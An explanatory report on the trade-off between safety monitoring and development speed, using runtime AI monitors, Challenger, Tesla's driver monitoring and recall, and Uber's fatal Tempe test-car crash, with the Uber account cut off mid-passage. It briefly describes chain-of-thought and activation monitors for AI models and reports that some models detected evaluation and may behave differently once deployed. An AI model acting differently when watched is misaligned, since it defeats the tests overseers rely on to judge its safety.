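# Monitoring safeguards and development speed in safety-critical AI engineering

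## What monitoring safeguards do and what they cost a project

A monitoring safeguard is equipment, software or staff meant to detect when a system, or the person supervising it, is entering a dangerous state. Examples include a camera that checks whether a driver is looking at the road, a program that reports when two sensors give conflicting readings, and an AI model that reads another model's output. Builders of vehicles, aircraft and industrial machines have used such safeguards for decades, and developers of large AI models now build their own.

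Monitoring takes money and time, and sometimes reduces performance, so managers always have a reason to refuse it, postpone it or leave it switched off. That choice is behind Tesla's dispute over how closely to watch its drivers and the test runs that OpenAI carried out without monitoring in 2026. Production pressure is the push from deadlines, budgets and rivals to release sooner or spend less.

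### What counts as monitoring

Some monitoring safeguards check the human supervisor. Driver monitoring uses sensors in the steering wheel or a camera on the face and eyes to detect whether a driver is attentive. Others check the machine, such as a diagnostic system that tests whether the machine's sensors and parts are working. A safety operator, a person in or near an automated vehicle who must intervene if it errs, is also a monitoring safeguard, but the operator's attention can lapse. AI laboratories have added chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a monitor, usually another model, looks for signs of harmful intent in the reasoning text a model writes while working. They also use activation classifiers, small detectors that read a model's internal activity rather than its text.

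*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic design for a safety monitor, in which software observes a system's inputs, states, outputs and surroundings and compares them with safety rules that experts wrote beforehand. This works when engineers can measure the hazard and express it as a rule, but neural networks make both hard. When a network finds the runway in a camera image during landing, for example, there is often no simpler method to check it against, and a rule about the value of a single artificial neuron would mean nothing to a safety engineer.

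Dario and colleagues sort the monitors that people have built for such networks by what they look for:

- conditions outside those the designers approved, such as the wrong weather or location;
- inputs unlike the data the network learned from;
- inputs that this particular network is about to get wrong, whether or not they look unusual.

A network can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on an ordinary one, so a monitor that detects only unfamiliar images will miss some errors and raise some false alarms.

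Detection also has to lead to a response. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, has designers specify five things for every monitored condition: the assumption at stake, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has authority to resolve the event. Even an accurate alarm gives no protection if it sounds too late for safe intervention.

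Testing before release measures how a system behaves under conditions the testers chose, while a monitor looks for danger as it arises. Test results can help determine whether a team passes a release gate, a condition it must meet before it may test, train further or release a system. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, give several reasons why AI developers need both tests and monitors. Test environments leave out most of what real users do. The same model can answer the same request differently on two occasions. Some models have also detected that they were under evaluation, so they may act differently in use. The report covers systems already in service, but monitors matter before release too. For example, a prototype car on a public road needs a person or an automated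 system watching it.

An emergency stop is a control that brings a machine to a safe state when a person triggers it. ISO's international standard *Safety of machinery* (2015) requires the stop to be triggered by a single human action, to be available at all times and to override the machine's other functions. The design must also let the person press the button without first having to weigh the consequences. Because the button does not detect danger, somebody has to notice it first. ISO therefore classes the emergency stop as a complementary measure and forbids designers to use it as a substitute for other safeguards.

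### The bill a project leader sees

Parts and engineering time are the easiest costs to budget. A hypothetical $40 camera adds little to the cost of one car but $40 million across a million cars. Software monitors need computing power instead, which engineers express as overhead, the extra computing a monitor uses as a share of the computing being monitored. Someone must then tune the thresholds, read the alerts and decide how to respond.

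Delay can harm a project more than all of this. Adding a monitor late may mean new wiring, new tests or another round of approval, and a competitor may release its product in the meantime. Monitoring also hurts performance, because a monitor that can pause a robot or block an AI model's action will sometimes do so when nothing is wrong, which users resent.

The broadest survey of these complaints for AI comes from Rao and colleagues, who drew on 2025 workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and on a review of 87 papers. Participants described high computing costs, especially for long tasks by AI agents, the expense of keeping humans in the loop, and difficulty hiring people qualified to oversee the work. One said customers had to want monitoring before anyone would pay for it. Others described a "move fast and break things" attitude even in high-consequence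 fields, and said that organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost. These accounts describe what people in the field find difficult but include no cost figures, so they cannot show whether the costs are large relative to the projects.

Monitoring records can expose a company to legal liability, a cost that rarely appears in a budget. If a monitor logs 400 near misses, a lawyer for an injured person can ask for those logs as evidence that the company knew of a hazard. Written deliberations carry the same risk. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, the case over the Ford Pinto, a California court treated Ford's weighing of lives and limbs against profits as evidence of "callous indifference to public safety". A manager could conclude that it is legally safer not to monitor. Logs can also help the company if they show that staff saw the warnings and fixed the fault, but a company can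 count on this only if it expects to act on its alarms.

Monitoring safeguards also have a benefit that people rarely see. If a chime makes a distracted driver look up, no one learns whether the car would otherwise have crashed. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) examines the same difficulty in maintenance and quality improvement at more than a dozen companies, in industries from semiconductors to oil. When output falls short of target, managers press staff to produce more, and staff find the time by skipping maintenance. Output rises at once, and because equipment takes months to wear, the shortcut looks like good management during a "grace period". Then performance drops, the gap to the target widens, and the pressure to skip maintenance grows.

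Safety monitors fit this pattern by analogy, but the problem is worse in one respect because neglect is harder to notice. Someone will eventually notice a neglected machine's poorer yields, but a car without driver monitoring drives as well as before until it crashes. By then, the manager who saved the money may have moved on.

### The break-even rule

A simple inequality puts costs and benefits on the same scale. Let p be the chance of a serious incident over the period in question, d the share of such incidents that the monitor would catch in time, L the loss from an incident and C the full cost of the monitor. The monitor pays for itself when

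p × d × L > C

or, solved for the probability, when p exceeds C ÷ (d × L). The figures below are invented.

| Case | C | d | L | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | $2m | 0.6 | $100m | 3.3% |
| With $5m added for delay | $7m | 0.6 | $100m | 11.7% |
| With delay, company bears only $20m of the loss | $7m | 0.6 | $20m | 58% |

The delay affects the result more than the monitor's price does. Two people who agree about the hazard and the hardware can still disagree about the decision because only one of them takes the launch delay into account.

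In the last row, other people bear most of the harm. If the true chance of an incident is 20%, the monitor prevents an expected loss of $12 million (0.2 × 0.6 × $100 million) and costs $7 million, so it is worth having. But the company's own share of that saving is $2.4 million, so a manager who looks only at the company's accounts will turn it down, even with a correct estimate of the risk and correct arithmetic.

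Courts have used a similar rule for decades. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed that a party is negligent if it omits a precaution when B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of injury and L is the size of the loss. The law review article *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* specifies that the burden should be compared with the expected harm the precaution would have avoided, and the formula above accounts for this with d. Hand's L includes the whole injury, whoever suffers it, and liability for negligence is one way to move a company from the bottom row of the table towards the middle one. The precaution in dispute was itself a monitoring safeguard. According to the casebook entry H2O's *United States et al. v. Carroll Towing Co., Inc., et al*, a barge loaded with flour had broken free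 and sunk, and the defendant argued that the barge's charterer shared the blame because the only attendant had gone ashore.

The rule's weak point is that nobody knows p for a new product, so a project sponsor can usually find a defensible estimate on the side of the threshold they prefer.

### False alarms

A false alarm is an alert raised when nothing is wrong. When danger is rare, even an accurate detector produces far more false alarms than true ones. In an invented example, a product has 10 million sessions, 10 of them dangerous, and its detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the safe ones. That produces about 10,000 false alarms, so even if the detector catches every dangerous session, only about one alarm in a thousand is real. To reduce false alarms to the number of true ones, the error rate on safe sessions would have to fall to one in a million.

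How much this matters depends on who receives the alarms. If they go to the users, each user sees a false alarm once in a thousand sessions, or about every 500 days for someone who drives twice a day, and few would complain. If all 10,000 go to a review desk and each takes five minutes, reviewing them takes about 830 hours, or 21 working weeks for one person, to find 10 real cases, and the reviewer will be tempted to skim. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists "alert overload" among the ways a monitor can fail, alongside stale data and wrong thresholds.

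Raising the threshold cuts false alarms but also lets more real dangers through. In the first row of the table, halving d from 0.6 to 0.3 doubles the break-even probability to 6.7%. The complaint that a monitor raises too many false alarms can therefore be a sound engineering objection. It is also easy to make in bad faith, and one can tell which it is by asking for the measured error rates.

### How safeguards wear away under pressure

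The break-even rule describes a single decision, but projects more often lose safeguards through many small decisions. Two accounts of how this happens have shaped safety research.

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as movement inside a space bounded by bankruptcy, unbearable workload and unsafe operation. Management demands efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to work to avoid overload. Both pressures push the organisation towards unsafe operation. Safety campaigns push back, but only for as long as someone keeps them going.

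Rasmussen argues that layers of protection also hide the drift towards unsafe operation. When a plant has several independent defences, disabling one "has no immediate, visible effect". Each department trims its own margin without knowing what the others have trimmed. He traces the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge to separate choices about ship design, harbour, cargo, passenger numbers and scheduling, made by people who could not see the combined result. He recommends making the limit of safe operation visible to those working near it, since "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel". Monitoring safeguards make that limit visible, so cutting them is especially harmful because the organisation can no longer see how close it is. Rasmussen also warns that people adapt to added safety margins by using them up, and cites radar and anti-lock brakes.

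His evidence consists of court reports on Zeebrugge, Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl, together with field studies of people at work. This is strong evidence of how drift works, but it cannot show how often drift ends in an accident, because all four court cases are disasters and there is no matching set of firms that faced the same pressure and had no accident.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA in far more detail. The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, when rubber O-ring seals failed in a booster joint. A presidential commission described managers who broke rules to keep to a schedule. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recounts how she started with the same view and gave it up. Three supposed violations she examined closely turned out to comply with NASA's rules. The "waivers" that had angered the commission were signed documents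 recording an extra review.

Vaughan instead found what she called the normalisation of deviance. Engineers would find damage to the O-ring seals after a flight and treat it as a sign of danger. They would analyse it, conclude that the risk was acceptable, and fly again. The safe return then became a precedent for accepting the same damage, and later somewhat more. Managers and engineers made these judgements together, and production pressure influenced them through compromises between cost, schedule and safety that both groups regarded as normal. One booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on parachutes, because a failed parachute sank an expensive booster, whereas eroded O-rings "didn't have serious economic consequences".

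No monitoring safeguard covered the space shuttle's seals in flight. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* notes that engineers could not get readings from the seals until the shuttle came back, so they relied heavily on the record of safe returns. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss, but this was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because a vehicle with an 11.7% chance of disaster on every flight would still survive 24 in a row about one time in twenty.

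Vaughan's account rests on more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, public testimony and her own interviews. This is unusually good evidence about what people believed before an accident, because most of it predates the accident or comes from those who made the decisions, but it covers only one agency. *System Effects* extends her argument to the shuttle Columbia, lost in 2003 after NASA had come over the years to accept foam breaking off the fuel tank. Columbia is weaker support than an independent case would be, because Vaughan worked on the inquiry's staff and the investigators used her Challenger findings as their comparison. She also found that NASA did halt flights for unmistakable threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but put the schedule first when the signals were ambiguous.

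The two accounts suggest different fixes. If Rasmussen is right that people drift because they cannot see the boundary of safe operation, better measurement should help. At NASA, the damage was measured, reported and widely known, but the organisation changed its mind about what it meant. A new sensor alone would not have prevented that, because NASA needed someone outside the programme who could insist on the original threshold.

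An independent safety authority is a person or body that can block a project and does not report to the manager who owns its schedule. After the Challenger accident, the presidential commission recommended something close to this, a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety staff throughout NASA. Vaughan reports that NASA created the office without the direct authority, and that safety staff at its centres were still funded by the activities they oversaw. This arrangement was still in place at the time of Columbia's final flight.

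## Driver monitoring at Tesla and General Motors

In October 2015 Tesla released Autopilot, which steers, brakes and accelerates on roads with clear lane markings. General Motors followed about two years later with Super Cruise, which does much the same on selected highways. Both depend on a driver who keeps watching the road. Tesla checked for this by measuring force on the steering wheel, and General Motors by pointing a camera at the driver's face. In May 2018 the Wall Street Journal reported that Tesla's engineers had repeatedly proposed better sensors, including eye tracking, and that executives had rejected the proposals.

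### Why the driver has to keep watching

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation by level. Autopilot and Super Cruise are both Level 2, which means the car controls its steering and speed, but the driver must supervise it and be ready to take over at any moment. The design depends on the driver's attention because the software cannot handle every situation.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them, cites decades of research in which people performed poorly at watching machines and grew complacent when a machine worked reliably for long periods. More reliable software can therefore make drivers less attentive, because a driver whose car makes a mistake every 10,000 miles has less reason to watch the road than one whose car makes a mistake every ten. Elon Musk, Tesla's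 chief executive, made a similar point when he told analysts that serious crashes almost always involved experienced users who had become complacent, according to Engadget's *Tesla reportedly nixed Autopilot safeguards for cost and ineffectiveness* (2018).

However, one study found that drivers using Autopilot were watching the road and took over in time when they returned to manual control. The MIT researcher Lex Fridman described the study in *Elon Musk*, a 2019 podcast interview. His team filmed drivers and examined about 18,900 of these takeovers. This sample leaves out the most important case, in which the car needed help and the driver never noticed. Fridman also acknowledged that he had studied only a small subset of drivers.

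### How the sensors work and fail

A torque sensor measures the twisting force that a driver's hands put on the steering wheel. Power steering already includes one, so it costs a carmaker almost nothing extra. The sensor can miss a hand resting lightly on the wheel, which produces a false alarm. Roy (2018) notes in an opinion article, *Elon Musk Reportedly Rejected Driver-Monitoring for Tesla Autopilot*, that a piece of fruit or a water bottle wedged into the wheel will fool the sensor into registering a hand.

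A capacitive sensor is a conducting layer in the rim of the steering wheel whose electrical charge changes when a hand touches it. Roy puts the cost of the sensor's coil at under $10, or nothing in a car that already has a heated wheel, and says that fruit and bottles do not register as hands. But a hand on the wheel gives little indication of where the driver is looking. The NTSB raised this objection to Tesla's torque sensor, and it applies to any sensor that detects only hands.

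A camera comes closer to measuring attention. Super Cruise's camera sits on top of the steering column and follows the driver's head using infrared light, which works in the dark without dazzling the driver. Roy found the camera on sale as a replacement part for $261, and the matching steering wheel, which holds the infrared lamps, for $367 more than a plain one. The total is $628 at retail, before any software fee, and a carmaker buying in bulk would presumably pay much less. But SlashGear's *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* reports that sunglasses or a piece of paper over the lens can defeat Tesla's current camera. No camera can tell whether a driver who is looking straight ahead is thinking about the road, either.

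Warnings have to come soon enough to help, whatever sensor triggers them. The NTSB cites an experiment by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in which drivers paid more attention when a prompt followed two seconds of inattention rather than seven. Alerts that combined a visual signal with sound or vibration were also better than a single signal at getting drivers to regain control. The experiment supports cameras only indirectly, in that a camera can flag two seconds of looking away, whereas a torque sensor set to two seconds would repeatedly alert drivers with a light grip.

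Tesla's warnings came much later than that. The table gives the NTSB's figures for how long drivers could keep their hands off the wheel before the first warning.

| Setting | Time before first warning | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla in the US, March 2018, some highway conditions | up to 3 minutes | 3.3 miles at 65 mph |
| Tesla in the US, early 2020, at 25 mph | 60 seconds | 0.4 miles |
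| Tesla in the US, early 2020, at 90 mph | 10 seconds | 0.25 miles |
| European rule | at most 15 seconds | 0.3 miles at 65 mph |

Tesla told the NTSB that its cars in Europe met the European timings. The delay is a software setting, so the price of parts cannot explain why Americans could drive for longer without a warning. Tesla might have chosen the longer delay to avoid annoying them.

### The 2018 dispute

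Jalopnik's *Tesla Didn't Add Eye-Tracking And Steering Wheel Sensors To Autopilot Over Cost* reproduces the main passages of the Wall Street Journal report, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Engineers had proposed sensors to keep drivers' eyes on the road or hands on the wheel both before and after Autopilot's 2015 launch. Musk and other executives refused because of the cost, doubts that the technology worked, and concern that oversensitive sensors would annoy drivers by beeping too often. "It came down to cost, and Elon was confident we wouldn't need it," one source said. Executives also made clear that every vehicle had to reach a certain profit margin. Engadget's summary adds that eye tracking might not work well for drivers of different heights.

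Musk replied on Twitter that the story was false and that eyetracking was "rejected for being ineffective, not for cost." A Tesla spokesperson said the company had explored many technologies before choosing the wheel sensor with visual and audible warnings, and that the Autopilot team made decisions only to improve safety and the customer's experience.

These accounts overlap more than the argument suggests. The Journal's sources listed doubts about effectiveness among Tesla's reasons for not adding eye-tracking, and Musk denied only the part about cost. Neither he nor the spokesperson gave a test result. Electrek's *Tesla chose not to add eye-tracking to Autopilot because it’s ineffective* says the site asked Musk what had proved ineffective but had no answer by publication.

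Roy thinks only cost can explain why Tesla left out a capacitive sensor, since the sensor works and costs a few dollars. But a new sensor also takes engineering time and brings its own false alarms, so cost may not be the only reason. Across the roughly two million cars that Tesla later recalled, a $10 part would cost about $20 million and a $628 set of parts about $1.3 billion. However, Electrek pointed out that the Model 3 already had a driver-facing camera, which Tesla had left switched off. Tesla had therefore already paid for a camera in that model, although Roy did not know whether it could monitor a driver.

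The source said Musk was "confident we wouldn't need it," and that confidence may explain more than the price does. Someone who expects the car to drive itself within a year or two will apply the break-even rule to a short period and estimate a small chance of a serious incident, so even a cheap monitor can look like a waste.

### What General Motors gave up

General Motors included a driver-facing camera in Super Cruise from its launch on the 2018 Cadillac CT6. Electrek's publisher tried it and found the eye tracking effective but annoying. One test drive is limited evidence, but it suggests that both sides of the argument at Tesla had a point: the technology could work in a production car, and the executives' worry about irritating customers was reasonable.

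General Motors' caution delayed Super Cruise and limited where drivers could use it. Autopilot reached customers two years earlier, and Roy attributes the gap to Musk's wish to be first and General Motors' willingness to wait. Roy's article is an opinion piece and does not say how much of the two years was spent on the camera. Super Cruise worked only on highways that General Motors had mapped and tested, while Tesla drivers could switch on Autopilot almost anywhere the car could detect lane markings. Fridman saw an advantage in Tesla's approach, because drivers learn a system's limits by using it widely.

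Launching early also gave Tesla more data. In the 2019 interview Musk said that more than 400,000 Teslas on the road had the full set of sensors, and guessed that all other makers together had 5,000 comparable cars. Recordings from customers' cars help train the software, so General Motors' choice had a real disadvantage, because a company that launches later and on fewer roads has less data to learn from.

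It is harder to establish whether the caution saved lives. Super Cruise combined a camera with a restriction to suitable roads, so even a clean safety record would not isolate the camera's effect. Crash counts for the two systems are not comparable either, because Tesla's cars report many crashes automatically, while most of the other carmakers that NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customers to report them.

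### Musk's forecast

Fridman favoured camera monitoring and pressed Musk on it in 2019. Musk replied that the question would soon be moot. He said driver monitoring makes sense while a system is no more reliable than a human, but adds little once the system is dramatically more reliable, at which point letting the driver intervene makes the car less safe. He compared drivers to the operators who once worked lifts with a lever, whom nobody would want back. He said Tesla would need to detect hands on the wheel for "at least" six months or so, and that he would be "shocked" if human intervention were not reducing safety by the following year.

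The reasoning holds if the premise is true, but the timetable was wrong by years. In January 2026 Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable successor to Autopilot, was still Level 2 software that required full attention, according to Ott (2026), in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*. NHTSA was then investigating 62 complaints that cars using FSD had broken traffic laws, such as by running red lights. Tesla has argued to regulators and courts that it repeatedly tells drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. By Musk's own test, therefore, monitoring made sense throughout those years. The software did improve a great deal, and in September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, robotaxis that have no steering wheel or pedals, as NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records.

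Tesla also cut back the sensors that watch the road. Musk still listed radar among them in the 2019 interview, but in 2021 Tesla stopped fitting it to new Model 3 and Model Y cars in North America. The Washington Post later reported that some of Tesla's engineers had objected. Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reports that NHTSA was examining nine crashes in which FSD failed to alert drivers quickly when fog, glare or other poor conditions kept the cameras from picking out hazards. NHTSA (2026) said it would study how well Tesla's updated diagnostic system detects degraded camera vision and warns the driver. Tesla told the regulator that its newer software would have prevented three of the nine crashes. The removal of radar may have contributed to the crashes, but the investigation does not establish that radar would have prevented any of them.

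### What crash investigators found

The NTSB investigated four crashes between May 2016 and March 2019 in which Autopilot was on. In two of them, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, the car drove under the side of a lorry crossing its path and the driver died. In Culver City, California, in January 2018, a car hit a parked fire engine at 31 mph. The fourth crash, in Mountain View, California, in March 2018, shows most clearly how the driver-monitoring system behaved.

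Autopilot steered a Model X out of its lane and into the paved wedge between the highway and an exit ramp about six seconds before the car crashed. With no car ahead, it then accelerated towards its set speed of 75 mph and hit a damaged crash cushion at about 71 mph. The driver, who died, neither braked nor steered, and a game was active on his phone. Autopilot had warned him three times earlier in the trip to put his hands on the wheel. It gave no warning in the final 15 minutes, although his hands left the wheel several times for more than ten seconds. The sensor registered no force on the wheel for 43% of the last minute.

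The monitor worked as Tesla had configured it. It allowed up to three minutes without hands on the wheel under some highway conditions, and the driver stayed within that limit. The NTSB named the ineffective monitoring as a contributing factor, along with the driver's distraction and the limits of Autopilot's vision system. The highway authority had also failed to repair the crash cushion after an accident 11 days earlier, and the NTSB concluded that the driver would most likely have survived if the cushion had been working. An eye-tracking camera could probably have warned him many times before the final six seconds, though he could have ignored those warnings too.

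In 2017, after the Williston crash, the NTSB asked six carmakers to develop better ways of sensing whether a driver is engaged. By early 2020, Tesla was the only one that had not officially responded. However, it had shortened its alert times in software updates after the Williston and Mountain View crashes and told investigators about the changes.

### The recall

NHTSA can pressure a manufacturer to issue a recall, and its investigation of Autopilot covered far more crashes. The agency's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes reported between 2018 and August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path, and these 211 crashes killed 14 people.

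For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. The estimate was at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes (54%) and at least ten seconds in 19. In the 135 incidents where data showed what the driver did, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. NHTSA noted that the drivers had crashed despite meeting Tesla's requirements for engagement, so the monitor had failed to detect inattentive drivers.

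A sample made up of crashes cannot show how many others the warnings prevented, and NHTSA did not claim that it could. The agency's comparison with other makers helps address this gap. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for pairing weak driver monitoring with a system that drivers could use so freely. It also criticised Autosteer for resisting a driver's small steering corrections and then switching off. Rival systems allowed such corrections, which keeps the driver involved.

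In December 2023, after two months of meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled every US car with Autopilot, acknowledging that the controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists its five parts:

- an optional way to switch Autopilot on with a single pull of the stalk, after which an accidental steering override cancels the speed control too;
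- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway;
- closer monitoring just after the driver engages Autopilot;
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings;
- larger alerts, placed higher on the screen in the Model 3 and Model Y.

The update required almost nothing of owners, and NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that it had been installed in 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or about 99%, by January 2026. It is less clear whether the update worked. NHTSA opened a review of the remedy in April 2024, after identifying 20 crashes in updated cars. With the cabin camera covered, staff at its test centre found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The single-pull option was off by default in recalled cars, and drivers could change the setting while driving. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity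 of one of the new checks since the recall, and NHTSA said it would look into why.

Twenty crashes in about four and a half months is a lower rate than before, when NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same three types in roughly the year to August 2023. But the 20 came from a preliminary count, and nobody outside Tesla knew how many miles the updated cars had driven on Autopilot. NHTSA asked Tesla for that mileage and, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024), gave the company until 28 August 2024 to answer the remaining questions. No public finding on the remedy has surfaced since.

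### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla has defended itself throughout mainly with statistics. In its 2018 statement, it said someone driving a Tesla with Autopilot hardware was 3.7 times less likely to be involved in a fatal accident, which Musk rounded up to about four. The company told Fortune (2019) that, over billions of miles, drivers using Autopilot remained safer than those driving without assistance.

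The first figure covers cars equipped with the hardware, whether or not Autopilot was on, so it also reflects every other difference between a Tesla and the average American car, such as its age, its owner and its automatic emergency braking. Fatal crashes are also rare, and Musk told Fridman in 2019 that there were too few to be statistically significant.

The comparison with and without Autopilot has a different problem, because Tesla designed Autopilot for divided highways, where there is no crossing traffic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers crash once per million miles on highways and three times per million miles in towns, and that Autopilot makes no difference. If people use Autopilot only on highways and split their manual miles evenly between highways and towns, they will crash once per million miles with Autopilot and twice without it, so Autopilot will look twice as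 safe.

Tesla's crash data also have gaps. NHTSA found that the company receives data largely for crashes that set off an airbag or another explosive safety device such as a seat-belt tensioner, and only if the car's antenna survives and has a signal. Airbags deploy in 18% of police-reported crashes in the US. Comparing Tesla's count with a national total of police-reported crashes could therefore make its cars look several times safer than they are. Some crashes also count unfairly against Autopilot. In one fatal crash in Texas, the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator to the floor and overridden the system, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

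Figures of this kind compare Autopilot with manual driving. Even perfect ones would not settle the eye-tracking dispute, because the engineers wanted to know whether Autopilot would be safer with a camera than without one.

### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S in the Florida Keys with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla 33% responsible, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026). The jury ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

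Tesla's appeal was still before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, in November 2026. The company argues that the driver's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash, according to Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*. The victims' side replies that the jury heard enough evidence that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash, as Curley reported in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026). Because their case rests on both marketing and engineering, the award can't be attributed to a missing camera alone.

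The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $172 million. They say that excessive punitive damages deter useful innovation, and business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce agree (Kang, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*, 2026). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answers that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, 2026).

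Both effects are possible, and the amount matters. Spread over the cars in the 2023 recall, $243 million is about $120 per car, which is many times Roy's price for a capacitive coil but well below the retail price of Super Cruise's camera and wheel. A manager who had expected one such verdict would have had a financial reason to fit the coil, if it could have prevented the crash, but perhaps not the camera.

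### Looser in America, stricter in Europe

By the time of the recall, Tesla was using the cabin camera in cars that had one. In 2024 it switched FSD to camera monitoring and stopped requiring American drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at any speed. UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring* gives this history, citing Electrek. The history is hard to reconcile with a belief that eye tracking does not work, although the cameras and software of 2024 may well do things that those of 2015 could not.

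Tesla then began to relax the reminders. In November 2025 Musk told shareholders that within a month or two the company would effectively allow drivers to text while using FSD. A month later he posted that whether a driver could text depended on the road situation. Texting while driving is illegal in 49 states, and NHTSA asked Tesla to explain the post. According to SlashGear, Musk later claimed that FSD version 14.3.3 "nags" drivers less.

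The same article describes a news report that had collected as many as 43 videos of people asleep in Teslas with FSD on, and a Canadian driver whom police in Ottawa charged in November 2026 for sleeping at the wheel. Such videos prove that drivers can get past the monitor, but not how often they do. SlashGear also criticises the car for sounding an alert but not pulling over when the camera detects a drowsy driver, a problem that a better camera would not fix.

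The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD in April 2026. One of its managers told Reuters that the European version monitors drivers more closely than the American one, according to CNA's *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software*. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to grab it at once, and RDW says that the system eventually locks out people who keep looking away. When Reuters reported allegations that Tesla had overstated its safety data in the application, RDW denied that the company had misled it and said that it had also run its own tests, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*. An update that RDW approved in November 2026 gives earlier warnings and requires hands on the wheel above 130 km/h where the law allows such speeds. Tesla must submit every software change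 to RDW before releasing it in the Netherlands, so it cannot loosen the monitoring there on its own.

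## Uber's test cars and the human safety monitor

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a modified Volvo XC90 belonging to the Advanced Technologies Group, Uber's self-driving software unit. Its safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat alone behind the wheel. Uber had trained her, was paying her to watch the road, and had pointed a camera at her, but she was streaming a television show on her phone.

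The fullest account of the crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which draws on the car's data, video recordings, interviews and Uber's records.

### The last six seconds

The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software classified each object and predicted where it would go next. The table shows what the car recorded about Herzberg over time.

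| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Prediction and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
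| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, with no room left to steer around it; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the car plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Bicycle | Vasquez turns the wheel |

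Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but the software discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed her classification. Without those positions it could not calculate which way she was moving, so it predicted her path from the type of object it had classified her as. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Uber's engineers had also not programmed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them and the operators encountered them routinely.

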